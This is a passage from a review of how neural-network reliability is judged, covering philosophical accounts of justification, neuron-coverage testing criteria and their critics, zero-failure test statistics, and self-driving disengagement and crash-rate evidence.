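A network's error rate depends on which cases people count. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses software that judged people's gender from photographs. It was right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% for the group on which it did worst. On a test set made up of four-fifths white men and one-fifth people from the worst group, its overall accuracy would be about 92%. With the proportions reversed, the same software would be about 72% accurate.

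If we measured reliability over all possible inputs, almost every network would count as unreliable. Buijsman cites an image classifier that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses when researchers rotated the vehicles. Yet people can apparently form justified beliefs from such classifiers' outputs in ordinary conditions.

Buijsman therefore proposes evaluating reliability over inputs similar to the actual one and over beliefs with similar content. For a white man's photograph, the relevant inputs are mostly other white men's faces. For the output "this is a hammer", the relevant cases are those where the network reports a hammer or a hammer is present, so both false alarms and misses count.

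The restriction on content makes a large difference to the face classifier's reliability. In a calculation meant to calm fears about their work, Wu and Zhang assumed that 0.36% of men are criminals, and that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 men, 360 would be criminals, and the network would flag about 320 of them along with about 6,975 innocent men. It would classify about 93% of the men correctly, which seems to satisfy the requirement that outputs be true most of the time. But only 4.39% of the men it flagged would be criminals. On Buijsman's approach, the reliability of the output "criminal" is also about 4%, even if the network works as well outside the experiment as in it.

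Choosing the similar inputs is harder. The same man may be over 60, wear glasses and stand in poor light, and the network may have a different error rate for each of these groups. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Buijsman suggests measuring similarity by a mathematical distance between inputs, but somebody must choose the distance and decide how far the range extends. He wants the range to be reasonably large but not too large. Durán accepts that systems may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, had success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. A doctor in a third country still has no rule for deciding which country's results apply.

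### Neither an instrument nor an expert

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) raises a separate objection to the comparison with a microscope. Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but argues that none of the familiar justifications explains why.

He thinks a good record on held-out data is not enough, because networks that score equally well in a test can behave very differently in use. Real data may also contain many unusual cases that the test missed.

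Scientists have more reason to trust physical instruments than their past performance. Galileo could rely on his telescope before anyone fully understood its optics because a stable physical process connected the image with the object. Similarly, mercury in a thermometer expands at the same rate whenever it warms. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out procedures whose principles scientists know and can defend. A trained network has neither advantage, because no physical process connects its answer with the world and nobody can state the general principles that its weights implement.

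Duede also rejects the comparison with human experts. People trust an expert partly because the expert has good reasons for a claim, and scientists lack the same access to the reasons behind a network's output. He concludes that deep learning needs a new account of justification.

Durán could answer that his combination of indicators is such an account, since it does not rely on a track record alone. But he would then have to drop the comparison with the microscope, or at least the part about optical laws. Testing a thermometer at two temperatures also tells us something about how it behaves at the temperatures in between, whereas a network can give different answers to two pictures that look identical to people.

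### Can statistics do without interpretability?

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that interpretability is a precondition for any plausible assessment of reliability. Every error estimate depends on assumptions, such as that future data will resemble past data, and statistics alone cannot justify them. To estimate how far a model can be trusted, scientists choose a class of reasonable rival models and then calculate how uncertain the prediction is within that class. Choosing that class is manageable for a theory with a few equations but much harder for a network with billions of parameters, where nobody knows which details of the training affect the result.

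Scorzato calls a model interpretable if people can identify and examine a fairly simple set of assumptions that determine its predictions. He does not require them to follow every step of a calculation, since that would rule out most modern science. His position is therefore closer to Durán's than it first appears. Both deny that accuracy is sufficient, and Durán's scientific indicators also concern the concepts and theories on which a system relies. They disagree about whether outside evidence can compensate when nobody can state the model's assumptions.

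Scorzato accepts that a network's reliability matters little when people check each result independently. Even if BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib for bad reasons, a clinical trial could still show whether the drug works. But the trial would then justify any belief that it works, and the algorithm's reliability would explain only why the drug was worth testing.

For outputs that nobody checks, people can estimate the error rate from a random sample taken where the system is used, without knowing the network's weights. The estimate applies as long as conditions there stay the same. Scorzato's argument is strongest when conditions change, because people have little basis for predicting which changes will affect an opaque network's error rate.

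### Weighing the indicators

Durán says that indicators come in degrees and that their importance depends on the context, but he leaves open how to rank them or resolve conflicts between them. In principle, probability theory offers a way to combine them. For each indicator, one divides the share of reliable systems that have it by the share of unreliable systems that have it. If the indicators are independent, multiplying the initial odds that a system is reliable by these ratios gives the new odds.

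Suppose a system is initially as likely to be reliable as not. Suppose also that 95% of reliable systems and 60% of unreliable ones score well on a held-out test, while 5% of reliable systems and 70% of unreliable ones fail on data from a new source. If a system passes the test but fails on the new source, the odds that it is reliable are (0.95/0.60) × (0.05/0.70), or about 0.11 to 1, which is a probability of about 10%.

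These percentages are invented, and Durán supplies no real ones. The indicators are also unlikely to be independent, because reviewers may accept a system because of its high accuracy. A simpler rule is to treat some failures as decisive, however accurate the system is. For example, Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study of this type in which pictures with different labels come entirely from different sources.

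Sorting the evidence about three systems by type of indicator shows how uneven it can be:

| System | Technical performance | Scientific practice | Social construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Zhang's classifier | Accuracy, AUC, random labels, added noise | No theory of crime | Public criticism and a reply |
| ACAS Xu networks | Simulated encounters and proofs | Properties written by the system's engineers | Repeated checks in an annual competition |
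| BenevolentAI | A search method with a good record | Knowledge graph of diseases, genes and drugs | Medical debate about side effects |

Three systems are too few to establish what published evaluations usually report. But technical indicators have a practical advantage, since a team can measure them before it publishes. Wu and Zhang's first paper contained several. They also tried their classifiers on four new photographs of each of ten male students, but they reported only that the results were consistent more than 83% of the time, not how many students the classifiers labelled criminal. Bowyer and colleagues reported how many faces their classifier labelled criminal in their third collection, and this showed that the classifier was useless on that collection.

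Most social evidence appears only after publication. The later study that reported 97% accuracy had passed peer review at a journal, but its authors agreed to retract it after criticism. Someone who read only the original paper would have seen a high score and known that reviewers had approved it, but would not have seen the objections that led to the retraction.

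## Counting activated neurons: coverage as a standard for adequate testing

A high test score doesn't measure how much of the system's behaviour the test exercised. Programmers face the same problem with ordinary software and usually measure code coverage, the share of a program that runs during testing. Statement coverage counts the instructions that have run at least once. Branch coverage also requires every "if" to come out both true and false.

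*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef. If inputs are 32-bit numbers, a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of finding the bug, but a coverage report would show that one branch had never run. Full coverage does not prove a program correct, in line with Dijkstra's limit on testing. For example, the faulty sorting program runs every statement on the list 3, 1, 2 and still sorts it correctly. Some standards set a minimum anyway. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels.

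Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network because every input passes through the same multiplications and additions. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons, the network's individual computing units. They therefore proposed counting the neurons that tests activate instead of the statements they run.

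### Neuron coverage on three inputs

A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold t. For a network with a set of neurons N, the neuron coverage of a test set T is

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

The formula in the paper has "for all x", but the surrounding text describes the version above.

Suppose a network should compute the difference between two numbers a and b, ignoring the sign. It has four neurons:

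- h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
- h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
- h₃ = ReLU(a + b − 3)
- y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃), the output

| Input (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y | Neurons activated so far (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 of 4 |

All three outputs are correct, and neuron coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 1.5 it would be 50%, because only h₂ and y exceed 1.5. The inactive neuron h₃ is a good clue, because the network's fault is in h₃ and no test has activated it. Adding the input (3, 3) activates h₃ and raises coverage to 100%, and the output of 0 is also correct. But on (3, 1) the network outputs 1 instead of 2, so a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed the fault.

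Ma and colleagues proposed finer criteria. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output, then measure the following:

- **k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each neuron's recorded range into k equal sections and counts the share of sections that the tests reach.
- **Neuron boundary coverage** counts how many of the regions below and above the recorded ranges the tests reach.
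- **Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the regions above the ranges.
- **Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for some input.
- **Top-k neuron patterns** is the number of different combinations of most active neurons across the layers.

If h₂ ranged from 0 to 3 on the training data and k is 4, the three test inputs reach the first and third quarters of its range, so its multisection coverage is 50%. An output of 3.5 would count towards both boundary coverage and strong activation coverage.

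*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, instead adapted a code criterion called MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the result. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one such criterion for networks, which checks whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

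### Who says what the right output is?

Activating h₃ exposes a fault only if somebody notices that the output is wrong. Testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. For the sorting program, the specification is the oracle. For most networks, people have to label each test input, which is expensive and sometimes hard. Pei and colleagues note that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it.

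Their program, DeepXplore, avoids labels by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. DeepXplore starts from an input on which all the networks agree and changes it in small steps to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂f_n(x), where the sum runs over all networks k except j.

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to the original answer c, j is a network picked at random, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The first two terms favor inputs on which network j disagrees with the others. The last term favors inputs that raise coverage, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms. Constraints keep the changes to the input realistic, for example by allowing only a uniform change in brightness.

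Pei and colleagues tried this on 15 networks and found thousands of wrong behaviours, averaging one per second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left for a picture of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

Comparing networks cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. It also requires several networks, which becomes less practical as training costs rise, as Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*

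Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester states how the output should respond to a known change in the input, without having to know the right output for either version. For a driving network f, the relation might be

|f(darkened x) − f(x)| ≤ 2°

If the network steers 5° left on the original picture and 6° right on the darker copy, the two angles differ by 11°, so at least one must be wrong. The guardrail case would violate this relation, although Pei and colleagues found it by comparing networks. Among later tools, DeepTest used metamorphic relations for steering angles, and DeepRoad added realistic rain and snow to the pictures.

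This solves only part of the oracle problem. A network that drives straight ahead in every picture satisfies the relation, just as a classifier that always answers "no bicycle" is locally robust everywhere. The relation is also reasonable only while the changed picture still shows the road. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that many of the driving images generated by DeepXplore and DeepTest had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels. A test failure on such an image is not evidence of a fault, because nobody could steer from it.

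### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The early evidence for coverage came from adversarial examples, inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. Ma and colleagues took a small network that reads handwritten digits and added 10,000 adversarial images to its 10,000 ordinary test images. Boundary coverage rose from 9.1% to 16.2%, and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. They inferred that higher coverage potentially means a higher chance of finding defects. But the larger set contained all the original images, so its coverage could not have been lower. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adversarial changes from that of doubling the number of images.

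Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, suggested that such results were more likely due to searching for adversarial examples than to high coverage. They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural examples were very sparse. In their initial experiments with natural inputs, they found no correlation between a test set's coverage and how many of its inputs the network misclassified.

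*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) disputes this last result, but it defends a different measure, which compares the combinations of values that occur in two sets of natural inputs. It concedes that the criticism may apply to DeepGauge.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They used eight networks: four for handwritten digits, two for small photographs and two for steering. They took sets of 100 images and changed them with two standard adversarial attacks, adding a term that rewarded the attack for spreading activity more evenly over the neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with different levels of coverage. They then correlated coverage, at four thresholds, with three qualities that a good test suite should have:

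| Quality | How they measured it | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Share of images on which the attack succeeded | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural inputs | Two automatic scores of image realism | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Varied outputs | How evenly the predictions were spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The choice of activation threshold could reverse the correlation between coverage and faults. For one digit network under one attack, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2. Correlations of 0.7 or higher counted as strong.

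Raising coverage can reduce variety because pictures of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than pictures of other digits. A program can therefore raise coverage by making the pictures look like an 8. When Harel-Canada and colleagues changed a balanced set of 300 digits to raise its coverage by about 40%, the network labelled 45% of them as 8. The researchers also give a hypothetical example with two neurons, one that detects vehicles and one that detects stop signs. A single picture containing both achieves full coverage, but doesn't test how the network handles a stop sign on an empty road.

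The fault-finding result should be interpreted more cautiously. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% with its highest weight. Adding a second goal to a search usually worsens its performance on the first, so this decline does not prove that high coverage itself makes tests worse, though it is still a good reason not to add the term. The experiment also counted only adversarial failures, which may be largely unrelated to the mistakes a network makes on ordinary pictures.

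Counting failures can also overstate the number of faults. If a pedestrian detector misses 50 people with umbrellas, the 50 failures may have one cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) therefore groups similar failures and treats each group as approximately one fault.

Evidence on robustness did not support coverage any better. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which found that networks with high coverage were not necessarily robust, or vice versa. The coverage measures correlated with one another, so reporting five of them provides less independent evidence than it seems to.

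### Newer criteria

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, responded to the poor correlations with a criterion called NLC, which they presented at a major software engineering conference in 2023. It has no thresholds. For each layer, it measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary over the test set and how they vary together:

NLC of a layer = (1/m²) Σ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

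Here m is the number of neurons in the layer, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each neuron paired with itself. The total for the network is the sum over its layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that NLC is not really a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10, the variance of its outputs is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the first two tests still cover everything they did before.

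Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, the final score is 62.5 if +5 and −5 run first and 100 if +10 and −10 run first. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found gaps between the highest and lowest scores of up to 4.22% on small photographs and up to 10.42% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. The last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total in every case, which largely defeats the purpose of measuring all the layers.

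Kim and colleagues also questioned Yuan and colleagues' evaluation of NLC, which checked whether NLC ranked certain test sets in a presumed order of quality. The evaluation presumed, for example, that ordinary test images are better than images with adversarial changes that leave the network's answers the same. Kim and colleagues tested this with 101 mutants, networks into which a tool had introduced typical developer mistakes. The ordinary images exposed 44 mutants and the altered ones exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that altered images are better, but it makes the presumed order doubtful.

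Inserted faults are a more convincing basis for comparing coverage criteria than adversarial examples, because the tester knows that the fault exists and what it is. Kim and colleagues recommend using them for this purpose until someone assembles a good collection of real faults.

Some researchers use a network's internal behaviour to select existing inputs rather than generate new ones. One measure, surprise adequacy, is higher the further an input's neuron outputs are from those seen in training. Another approach groups similar inputs into clusters and checks how many clusters a test set reaches. Kim and colleagues found that 40 images, one per cluster, could represent the diversity of a standard test set of 10,000 photographs by this measure. That would save a great deal of labelling, but any selection with one image from each cluster reaches every cluster, so the result does not show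 that 40 images find as many faults as the full set. If a fault affects 1% of pictures, 40 random pictures have about a 67% chance of missing it.

### Testing the network or the whole vehicle

All these experiments tested networks separately from the products that use them. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) examines how much this matters for driving. In model-level testing, a network receives recorded images and the tester compares its steering angles with a human driver's. In system-level testing, the network steers a real or simulated vehicle, and the test fails if the vehicle leaves the road.

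Tests on recordings and tests in a moving vehicle can disagree because a recording follows the human driver's path regardless of what the network outputs. In a moving vehicle, each steering error changes the camera's next image, so small errors can add up. The vehicle can also compensate for an occasional large error.

A 2020 study by Haq and colleagues found many simulated drives in which the car left its lane although the network's average error looked acceptable. Stocco and colleagues suspected that the averaging partly explained this. For example, a network's error might be 0.02 for 27 seconds and 0.5 for the last three seconds before the car leaves the road. The average over the whole drive is 0.068, which is below a limit of 0.1, but the error in the last three seconds is five times that limit.

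They repeated the comparison with two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car. For each network and setting, they used 18 safe drives and 18 that they made fail by corrupting the camera images, for example with fog. They measured the network's error only in the three seconds before a failure, taking the correct steering angle from the most similar image in the training data.

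| Network and setting | Failures detected (of 18) | Failures missed | False alarms (of 18 safe drives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulator | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Chauffeur, simulator | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Autumn, small car | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Chauffeur, small car | 18 | 0 | 5 |

Model-level testing therefore missed only 4 of 72 failures. It missed many more when Stocco and colleagues averaged over whole drives, as the earlier study had done. They examined Autumn's four false alarms and found that the network sometimes drove differently from the human but safely, for instance by starting a left turn a few frames earlier.

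The result is less helpful to a developer than it looks, because Stocco and colleagues knew which three seconds to examine only because the vehicle had already left the road. They showed that the network's errors are visible in hindsight, but did not show that a developer could have predicted the failures from recordings alone. They also used only one 11-metre track. They conclude that model-level and simulated tests can reduce the risk of later failures but do not replace field tests. Evidence from public roads also raises statistical problems of its own.

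System-level testing can reveal that the vehicle left the road but not which steering output was wrong, because nobody has a correct steering angle for a position that no human driver was in. A drive can also end safely even though the network was inaccurate, because the vehicle happened to compensate.

### A guide for the search

Defenders of coverage can reply that it was meant to guide the search for failures, not to certify a system. DeepXplore did find failures, and *TensorFuzz* (2018) brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. In this method, a program repeatedly changes inputs and saves those that add coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider neuron coverage useless, and Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could help guide test generation.

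This reply is only partly accurate historically. Ma and colleagues presented their criteria as a way to gauge whether testing was adequate. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) offers a tool whose coverage reports are meant to help practitioners assess "the adequacy of DNN testing". Even DeepXplore's algorithm stops when it reaches a desired level of coverage.

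Coverage also has to guide testing better than the alternatives do. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided searches with ordinary adversarial attacks, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, report that the coverage-guided method was less effective. DeepXplore's successes do not show that coverage is the better guide, because its search also rewards disagreement between networks. A fair test would run the same search with and without the coverage term, for the same length of time, and count the distinct faults each version finds.

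The analogy with code is also weaker than it first appears, because a 2014 study of conventional programs, cited by Harel-Canada and colleagues, found that code coverage, too, is not strongly correlated with how well tests find faults. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from the idea that running more statements makes testers more likely to find a problem.

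### What developers use

Ma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that testing in practice relied mainly on accuracy. Stocco and colleagues write that tests of driving networks have mostly been model-level because public datasets are easy to use. They add that companies commonly test on closed tracks before public roads. These are researchers' descriptions, not surveys of developers. The data-collection pipeline Kognic describes fits them because it selects scenes by events such as hard braking, not by which neurons were active.

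One plausible reason is that criteria based on a network's structure can take a lot of computation to measure when developers repeatedly retrain the network, as Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. In the four-neuron example, changing the −3 in h₃ to −10 would make the old coverage figure obsolete, because the input (3, 3) would no longer activate that neuron.

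Developers also define faults more broadly than researchers do in most coverage experiments. According to earlier research by Humbatova and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, developers count mistakes in the model's code and badly chosen training settings as faults. A coverage report does not identify either kind, but if a test set exposes mutants with the same mistakes, a developer has some reason to think it would also expose the real ones.

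## Failure rates under stated conditions: evidence from self-driving cars

Counting activated neurons gives little idea of how often a system will fail in use, so engineers also count failures directly to measure its reliability in the engineering sense. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it has three parts:

- a definition of failure;
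- an operational envelope, the range of users, inputs and surroundings that the claim covers;
- documented evidence that the system meets the claim within that envelope.

The evidence has to include exposure, meaning the miles, hours or demands in which failures could have occurred. Ten crashes in 100,000 miles is a crash rate 1,000 times higher than ten crashes in 100 million miles.

"The pedestrian detector is 99.99% reliable" is not a definite claim because it doesn't specify the driving conditions or what counts as a failure. A usable claim would be that, on dry roads in town at up to 50 km/h, the detector reports a pedestrian from at least 21 metres away in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters, and that it had no failures in 30,000 test encounters.

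### The zero-failure rule

The figure of 30,000 comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p and the tests are independent. The probability of n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure probability is below p, a tester makes n large enough that a system no better than p would be unlikely to pass:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

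The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For p = 1/10,000, the exact number of tests is 29,956. A test plan that allows one failure requires about 47,000.

The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of at least 1 in 10,000 demands would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a system that passed is good enough also depends on what people knew before the test, so it need not be 95%.

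A system slightly better than the limit will probably not pass. If its true failure probability is 1 in 20,000, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The rule also assumes that the tests come from the operational profile, that somebody recognises every failure, and that the system doesn't change during testing. Camera data can easily violate the independence assumption, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. At 30 frames per second, 30,000 consecutive frames are less than 17 minutes of video and should not be counted as 30,000 independent tests.

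### Deaths per mile and failures per billion hours

For events that can happen at any moment, the same reasoning gives a required exposure of about 3/λ, where λ is the highest acceptable rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate of road deaths at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To show that its death rate is lower, an automated fleet would have to drive between 214 and 273 million miles without a death.

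Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo's driverless taxis would need perhaps 20 years to cover enough miles to show whether their rate of fatal crashes differs from that of human drivers. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and its fleet has since grown quickly. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but it does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes and says its mileage is still too low to test for a difference in their rate.

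The number of miles a driverless fleet needs depends on the human rate used for comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024. That is 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles, so about 136 million driverless miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate at the 95% standard. This human rate is higher than the national rate partly because it counts each vehicle in a fatal crash. At this rate, human drivers would have about six involvements in 271 million miles. If a driverless fleet had none or one over that distance, that would be good evidence of a lower rate, while two would fall just short of the 95% standard.

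*Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper that Schneier cites in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, argued that people would need other measures besides side-by-side comparisons of self-driving cars and human drivers.

Passenger aircraft have a much stricter target, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years with 1,000 systems running day and night. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no realistic amount of testing can establish such rates.

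They also rejected the apparent shortcut of running two separately written programs and assuming that they fail independently. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independence would imply that both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one program's failures coincide with the other's, joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target rate. To meet the target, at most 1 failure in 10,000 may coincide. By the zero-failure rule, showing this takes about 30,000 failures with no coincidence. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting them takes 3 billion hours, so the shortcut saves no testing.

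### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), using probabilities for the failure rate itself. Suppose that before testing, every rate λ seems equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

∫ t e^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

When s = t, this probability is one half. If all people know about a system is that it has run for a year without failing, it has only an even chance of running for a second year without failing.

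People usually know more than that, but this knowledge has limits. Suppose engineers think a system's failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. After 10,000 tests without a failure, they can practically rule out 1 in 1,000. The other two possibilities remain almost equally likely, at 48% and 52%, because either kind of system would probably have passed every test. Anyone who is confident in the one-in-a-billion figure at this point must have been confident in it before the tests.

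Proofs can reduce the amount of testing more. If engineers have proved that a system cannot fail on 99% of the demands it will meet, all its failures come from the remaining 1%. If the failure probability on those remaining demands is below 1 in 100, the overall failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and showing this takes only about 300 tests drawn from the remaining demands. But engineers need to know the 99% figure from the operational profile, and the proved property has to exclude every failure that matters.

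For conventional critical software, engineers sometimes argue that a program may contain no faults at all. Bensalem and colleagues think this argument cannot be made for neural networks, because failures are too easy to find. Prior evidence about a network therefore tends to come from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations provide relevant evidence about crashes that humans cause, but they cannot reveal crashes that only software would cause.

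### California's disengagements

Companies can gather evidence faster by counting a more frequent event. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 of them, which Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox had reported for December 2017 to November 2019. They modelled the number of events N for company m in month t as

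N_mt ~ Poisson(exp(α_m + β_m t) × x_mt)

Here x is the number of miles driven that month, α sets the company's initial rate per mile, and β is the trend in that rate. A negative β indicates reliability growth, meaning that the failure rate falls as developers find and repair faults. For a network, the repair may be retraining.

In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so a company that expects nine events a month should usually see between six and twelve. Real counts are often overdispersed, meaning they vary more than this, perhaps because several cars meet the same roadworks. Pan and colleagues measured overdispersion by summing (observed − expected)²/expected over the months and dividing the total by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. The result, φ, should be about 1 if the Poisson model is right. If it is higher, multiplying the standard errors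 by √φ allows for the extra variation.

The intervals below follow from their rounded estimates and corrected standard errors.

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
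| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, so event counts are misleading without mileage. Its estimated trend β was −0.021, a fall of 2.1% a month or 22% a year. The evidence for this trend was borderline before the correction, since the estimate was 1.9 standard errors from zero and the usual threshold is 1.96. The correction raised the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016, leaving no clear evidence of a trend. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring rather than reported progress. Waymo may still have been improving, since the data are compatible with a fall of that size as well as with no change.

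Fewer disengagements do not necessarily mean safer driving, because the count depends partly on the human supervisor. A nervous supervisor takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. A company can also lower its rate by choosing easier routes. Pan and colleagues point out that disengagement counts miss dangerous behaviour that the supervisor does not interrupt, and they warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more serious. Once a company removes the supervisor, there are no takeovers from the driver's seat to count.

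Cruise's history shows that the disengagement rate may reveal little about serious failures. Cruise's rate fell by more than half each year during this period. In 2023, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise ended driverless operation that October. A count of disengagements could not have shown what the car would do after hitting someone. The crash does not refute the earlier trend, however, because the system could have changed in the four years between.

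### Driverless and human crash rates

Crashes are closer to what people care about, but companies and human drivers report them differently. Until 2025, American rules required companies to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To account for this, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' reports for July 2021 to December 2024. For each of 736 crashes on public roads, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles.

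*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. It compared rates of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which are easier to identify in both Waymo's records and those for human drivers, and raised the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its website.

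| Source and outcome | Miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable crashes | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

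The intervals for Waymo's own figures are calculated here from its crash counts, using a Poisson distribution. The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers.

Both sources report almost the same reduction in injury crashes, although Waymo's injury-crash rate for human drivers is two and a half times the one in Teoh and colleagues' study. Waymo raises the human rate to account for underreporting and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, but it also counts more of its own crashes as causing injury. Because the methods differ so much, their agreement makes it less likely that the adjustments produced either reduction. The two results are not fully independent, since both use the companies' crash reports and Waymo's own mileage.

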